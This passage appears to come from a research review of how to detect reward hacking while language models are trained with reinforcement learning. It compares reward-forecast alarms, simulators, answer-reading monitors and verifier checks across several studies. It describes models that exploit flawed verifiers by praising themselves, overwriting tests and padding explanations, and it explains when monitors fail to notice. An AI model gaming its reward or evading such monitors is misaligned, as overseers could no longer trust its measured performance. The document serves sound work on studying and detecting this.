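In the two self-praise runs, there are more than 400 steps before hacking starts, which should be enough to fit a baseline if the team measures every ten steps or so. Hacking then appears within a few steps. Average reward rises by 0.5 times the share of answers that acquire the feature, so an alarm set 0.05 above the forecast goes off when 10% of answers have changed, provided the clean score stays on its forecast course. The lowest bonus threshold for an onset is 0.08, which corresponds to 16% of answers,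 so the alarm could go off slightly before the official onset.

The method would also have caught hacking that harmed performance. On HealthBench, the model trained to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the original model. On a test of instruction following, the VerInstruct self-praise model scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 without the bonus.

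The method could still have failed to raise an alarm. According to the paper, measured reward kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell, so a forecast fitted before the curve began to bend might have predicted the climb. A falling clean score would also cancel part of the bonus. The 0.05 threshold comes from maths runs, and a reward from an AI judge may be noisier.

*SimHack* offers many more runs: 325, covering 33 recipes and over 19.3 million answers. Its dataset labels every answer as correct, a hack or neither, and defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. Its published plots show the share of hacks, not the reward, but the reward rule suggests what a monitor would have seen. Code that compiles earns 0.5, and code that solves the problem or satisfies the loophole earns another 3. If all the code compiled and the model solved 20% of problems,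 average reward would be 1.1. If successful hacks then replaced a random half of the answers, average reward would rise to 2.3.

A rise that large would be hard to miss with a sound baseline, although *SimHack* also counts failed attempts as hacks, and these add no reward. The runs are too short to supply that baseline. With the loophole that lets a model overwrite the tests, the 4-billion-parameter runs averaged 193 steps, which allows one or two measurements 100 steps apart. A team would need to get the baseline from reference runs with the loophole closed.

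### Hacking that rises smoothly

An exploit that takes hundreds of steps to spread can resemble ordinary learning. In the runs that Mahmoud and colleagues graded with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's scores peaked around the middle of training. The researchers also trained models against a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, in medicine and science. In all four runs, the training verifier's score peaked at the final checkpoint or one evaluation earlier.

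Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical test, confirmed that the later gains under the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, were not real. The model trained against it reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement on the test by step 450. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept improving and finished at 0.316.

A frozen forecast would probably have missed most of this exploitation, which was already common when the measurements began. In the science run with the weak verifier, the panel unanimously rejected 63% of newly credited criteria in the first comparison and 75% by the end. The earliest fitting window would therefore have included much undeserved reward, and exploitation grew gradually after that. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 19% and 28% with no upward trend, but the training score also rose until the end.

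The slow spread also occurred in larger models. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the share of wrongly credited criteria again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The format exploit in CHERRL suggests one reason hacking can be slow. When researchers asked the original model to produce each feature, it managed the three-part format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. The model had to learn the format before it could exploit it, so the hack spread at the pace of an ordinary skill. The feature's share of top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

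If the share among all answers grew at the same pace, a bonus of 0.5 would add about 0.05 to average reward over those 140 steps. That rise might eventually have set off an alarm if the forecast had been frozen before step 301, but a curve refitted at every measurement would probably have adjusted to fit it.

### Hacking that starts before the baseline

In three of the six hacked CHERRL runs, hacking began by step 116. Even with a measurement every ten steps, a team would have had only 6 to 11 points per run before hacking began, all from the start of the run, where the data give little evidence about the ceiling.

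Exploits that start early also tend to accompany good work. For the first 60 steps of each run, the researchers divided the odds of finding the rewarded feature in a good answer by the odds of finding it in a poor one. This odds ratio was 0.53 and 0.57 for the two self-praise runs, which hacked last, and between 0.91 and 1.09 for the three that hacked first. A plausible explanation is that training for quality also reinforces any feature common in good answers. There were only six runs, but if the pattern holds, exploits that accompany good work are especially likely to contaminate a baseline.

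In the language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, hacking was common before reinforcement learning began. Hacks made up 30% of the training examples, but the model trained on them produced hacks in 39.1% of its test answers and correct answers in 30.5%, so 56.2% of accepted answers were hacks. Reinforcement learning then replaced nearly all the correct answers with hacks. A different mix of examples gave the same result, with acceptance rising from 80.5% to 98.8% while correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

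No forecast could have been useful for these runs. Each run used only 320 answers, and the researchers measured progress at four points, with 32 answers each time. The sampling error of each measurement can be as large as 0.09. With the starting value fixed, a sigmoid has three unknowns, so fitting it would use all three remaining points and leave none to test the forecast.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes another early case. A 4-billion-parameter model had to name which of ten features explained an access-control policy's decision to allow or block a request. A program could list every minimal set of reasons for each decision, so the researchers could calculate true performance for every answer. One of their flawed verifiers checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize extra features, so the model learned to pad its explanations,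 in one case naming eight features when three mattered. The number of features it named diverged from the numbers in other runs within the first third of the 150 steps.

Another verifier in the same study checked only whether the model had stated the right decision. The model could already do that, so reward reached its maximum almost at once and left no curve to fit. Of the 150 steps, 137 provided no learning signal.

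A team also can't choose a safe window from when an earlier run began to hack. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, the differences between groups of five runs in *SimHack* imply that the onset step of a single run has a standard deviation of around 40% of the median. For a recipe with a median onset of 100 steps, about one run in three would start hacking before step 60 or after step 140.

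### Similar rewards with opposite results

Some of these studies also included honest or harmless runs from the same starting model, which helps show how often an alarm might be wrong. For example, Moya and colleagues trained some models with GRPO alone and others with an added correction based on checking whether accepted answers were correct.

| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
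| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted answer checked | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers checked | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The final acceptance rates differ by less than one percentage point, while correctness differs by more than 90. The acceptance rates are close partly because the researchers designed the correction to leave the growth of acceptance unchanged. Still, the runs show that hacking and correct answers can produce nearly the same reward. A simpler version of the correction, without that constraint, also produced 98.4% correct answers. In four of its five runs, acceptance first fell below its starting level, so a monitor would have been more likely to question these honest runs than the hacked ones. However, each measurement used 32 answers, so some of those dips could be noise.

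*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* trained the same model against several verifiers. In the next table, true performance is the score on 96 held-out explanations, which was 0.731 before reinforcement learning. Measured rewards are from the end of training, and paired values are from two seeds.

| Verifier | Final measured reward | Final true performance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
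| Ignores unnecessary reasons | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that true reasons appear | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| AI judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Policy with one rule missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| 15% random errors in reading each feature | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |

A rule that flagged any reward above 0.98 would have picked out five runs. Three were hacking by padding, one had stopped learning, and the fifth, the run with the AI judge, had learned about as well as the runs with the exact verifier. That is a respectable result for such a crude rule, but the threshold was chosen after seeing the data.

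Low reward was less informative. When one rule was missing from its copy of the policy, the verifier marked down many good explanations, but the model's true performance improved as much as under the exact verifier. Random errors produced similarly low reward but did limit the model's improvement. A monitor would have had the same reason to suspect an early plateau in both cases.

The size of an overshoot may also be a poor measure of the damage. The researchers repeated their experiments with different software, models and settings. The verifier that ignored unnecessary reasons overstated true performance by 0.14 to 0.31 in every configuration, but the harm varied much more. Compared with training on the exact reward, training with this verifier lowered true performance by 0.218 in the original experiment and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the ten repeats. Some of the repeats used a second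 model, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

### Alternatives to a reward forecast

*SimHack* uses a simulator to predict, before training, when hacking will begin. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer. It draws simulated answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for that prompt and others using effects learned from real runs. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and generated 100 simulated runs for each of eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when using five real runs of the target recipe.

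Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, probably because its runs rarely reached onset and so were labeled with their last step. These zeros lower both methods' average errors, which are 12.9% and 26.9% without that recipe. The simulator had almost no advantage in predicting the 20th percentile of onsets, which matters most to a team that wants to close its fitting window before hacking begins.

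The simulator also takes fairly little compute. Its ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 245 for five runs of the larger model, and a team can reuse it for other recipes. A monitoring team could use the predicted onsets to decide when to measure more often. However, the simulator needs earlier runs with labelled hacks, so it can't predict an unknown exploit.

CHERRL can be used to compare how well detectors that read answers find hacking already under way. An AI agent that could inspect any checkpoint, test hypotheses and run its own calculations found hacking in all six runs and estimated when it began with an average error of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also found hacking in every run, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps depending on the model they used.

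A fixed monitor did much worse. It read three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and it missed hacking in three of the six runs. A second version, which also received each answer's score, missed three runs too. Its average error on the runs it caught was 100 steps, compared with 72 for the first version.

This is only weak evidence against reward forecasts. The monitor had only 48 scores from a whole run, judged each checkpoint separately and did not fit a curve. The more successful agent also had access to the scores and could compare them over time, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the scores from that of the text. The main comparison covered only runs with hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rates.

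A team can also examine the verifier itself before training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and recorded how often it preferred the worse one. This selection error was 0.504 for the verifier that checked only the decision, no better than a coin toss, and 0.208 for the one that ignored unnecessary reasons. In the original experiment, the loss of true performance was roughly

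β*su*,

where *s* is the selection error on the training tasks and *u* is now the share of training steps that provide a learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that tended to score too high and 0.77 for those that tended to score too low.

The researchers fitted this formula after the original runs finished, and the constants fell to 0.565 and 0.175 with different software. Verifiers that scored too high were still more damaging. The formula can therefore help a team decide which verifiers to distrust, but it can't predict how much harm they will do. It also requires examples whose true quality the team already knows.

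Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second grader. They put the grading criteria in the model's instructions, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and measured how likely the model was to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token. The signal is

Δ = ℓ<sub>without criteria</sub> − ℓ<sub>with criteria</sub>.

Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if it could see the criteria. Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak verifier, Δ stalled or reversed while measured reward kept rising. The method depends on the model writing better answers when it can see the criteria, and it would not reveal flaws in the criteria themselves. Four runs with one 7-billion-parameter model are too few to show how reliable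 the method is, but it identified the right time to stop in cases where the reward curve did not.

### What a direct test would require

Testing reward forecasts directly would require little new training. Wong and colleagues already have ten runs with a loophole and ten without it, all from the same model. The *SimHack* researchers recorded rewards and labels at every step and plan to release them. A tester could build the baseline from some of the loophole-free runs, freeze it, and apply the same alarm to the remaining runs, with and without the loophole.

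The main results would be the share of hacked runs in which the alarm goes off before half of the answers are hacks, and the share of loophole-free runs in which it goes off at all. The tester should also compare the alarm with simple alternatives, such as reading 50 accepted answers at regular intervals. If reading answers detects the same runs earlier, the forecast adds little.

Twenty runs would give only a rough answer. Even if none of ten loophole-free runs triggered a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% at the same confidence would take 29 loophole-free runs with no false alarms, in addition to those used for the baseline.

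The labels also limit how precisely anyone can measure the delay before an alarm. Five of the CHERRL researchers independently judged whether the rewarded feature was absent, weak or dominant in 120 answers from around the onset of hacking. All five agreed on 71% of the answers, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring categories. The onset of the format exploit moved by 142 steps depending on the thresholds, so an alarm at step 400 could count as 99 steps late or 43 steps early.
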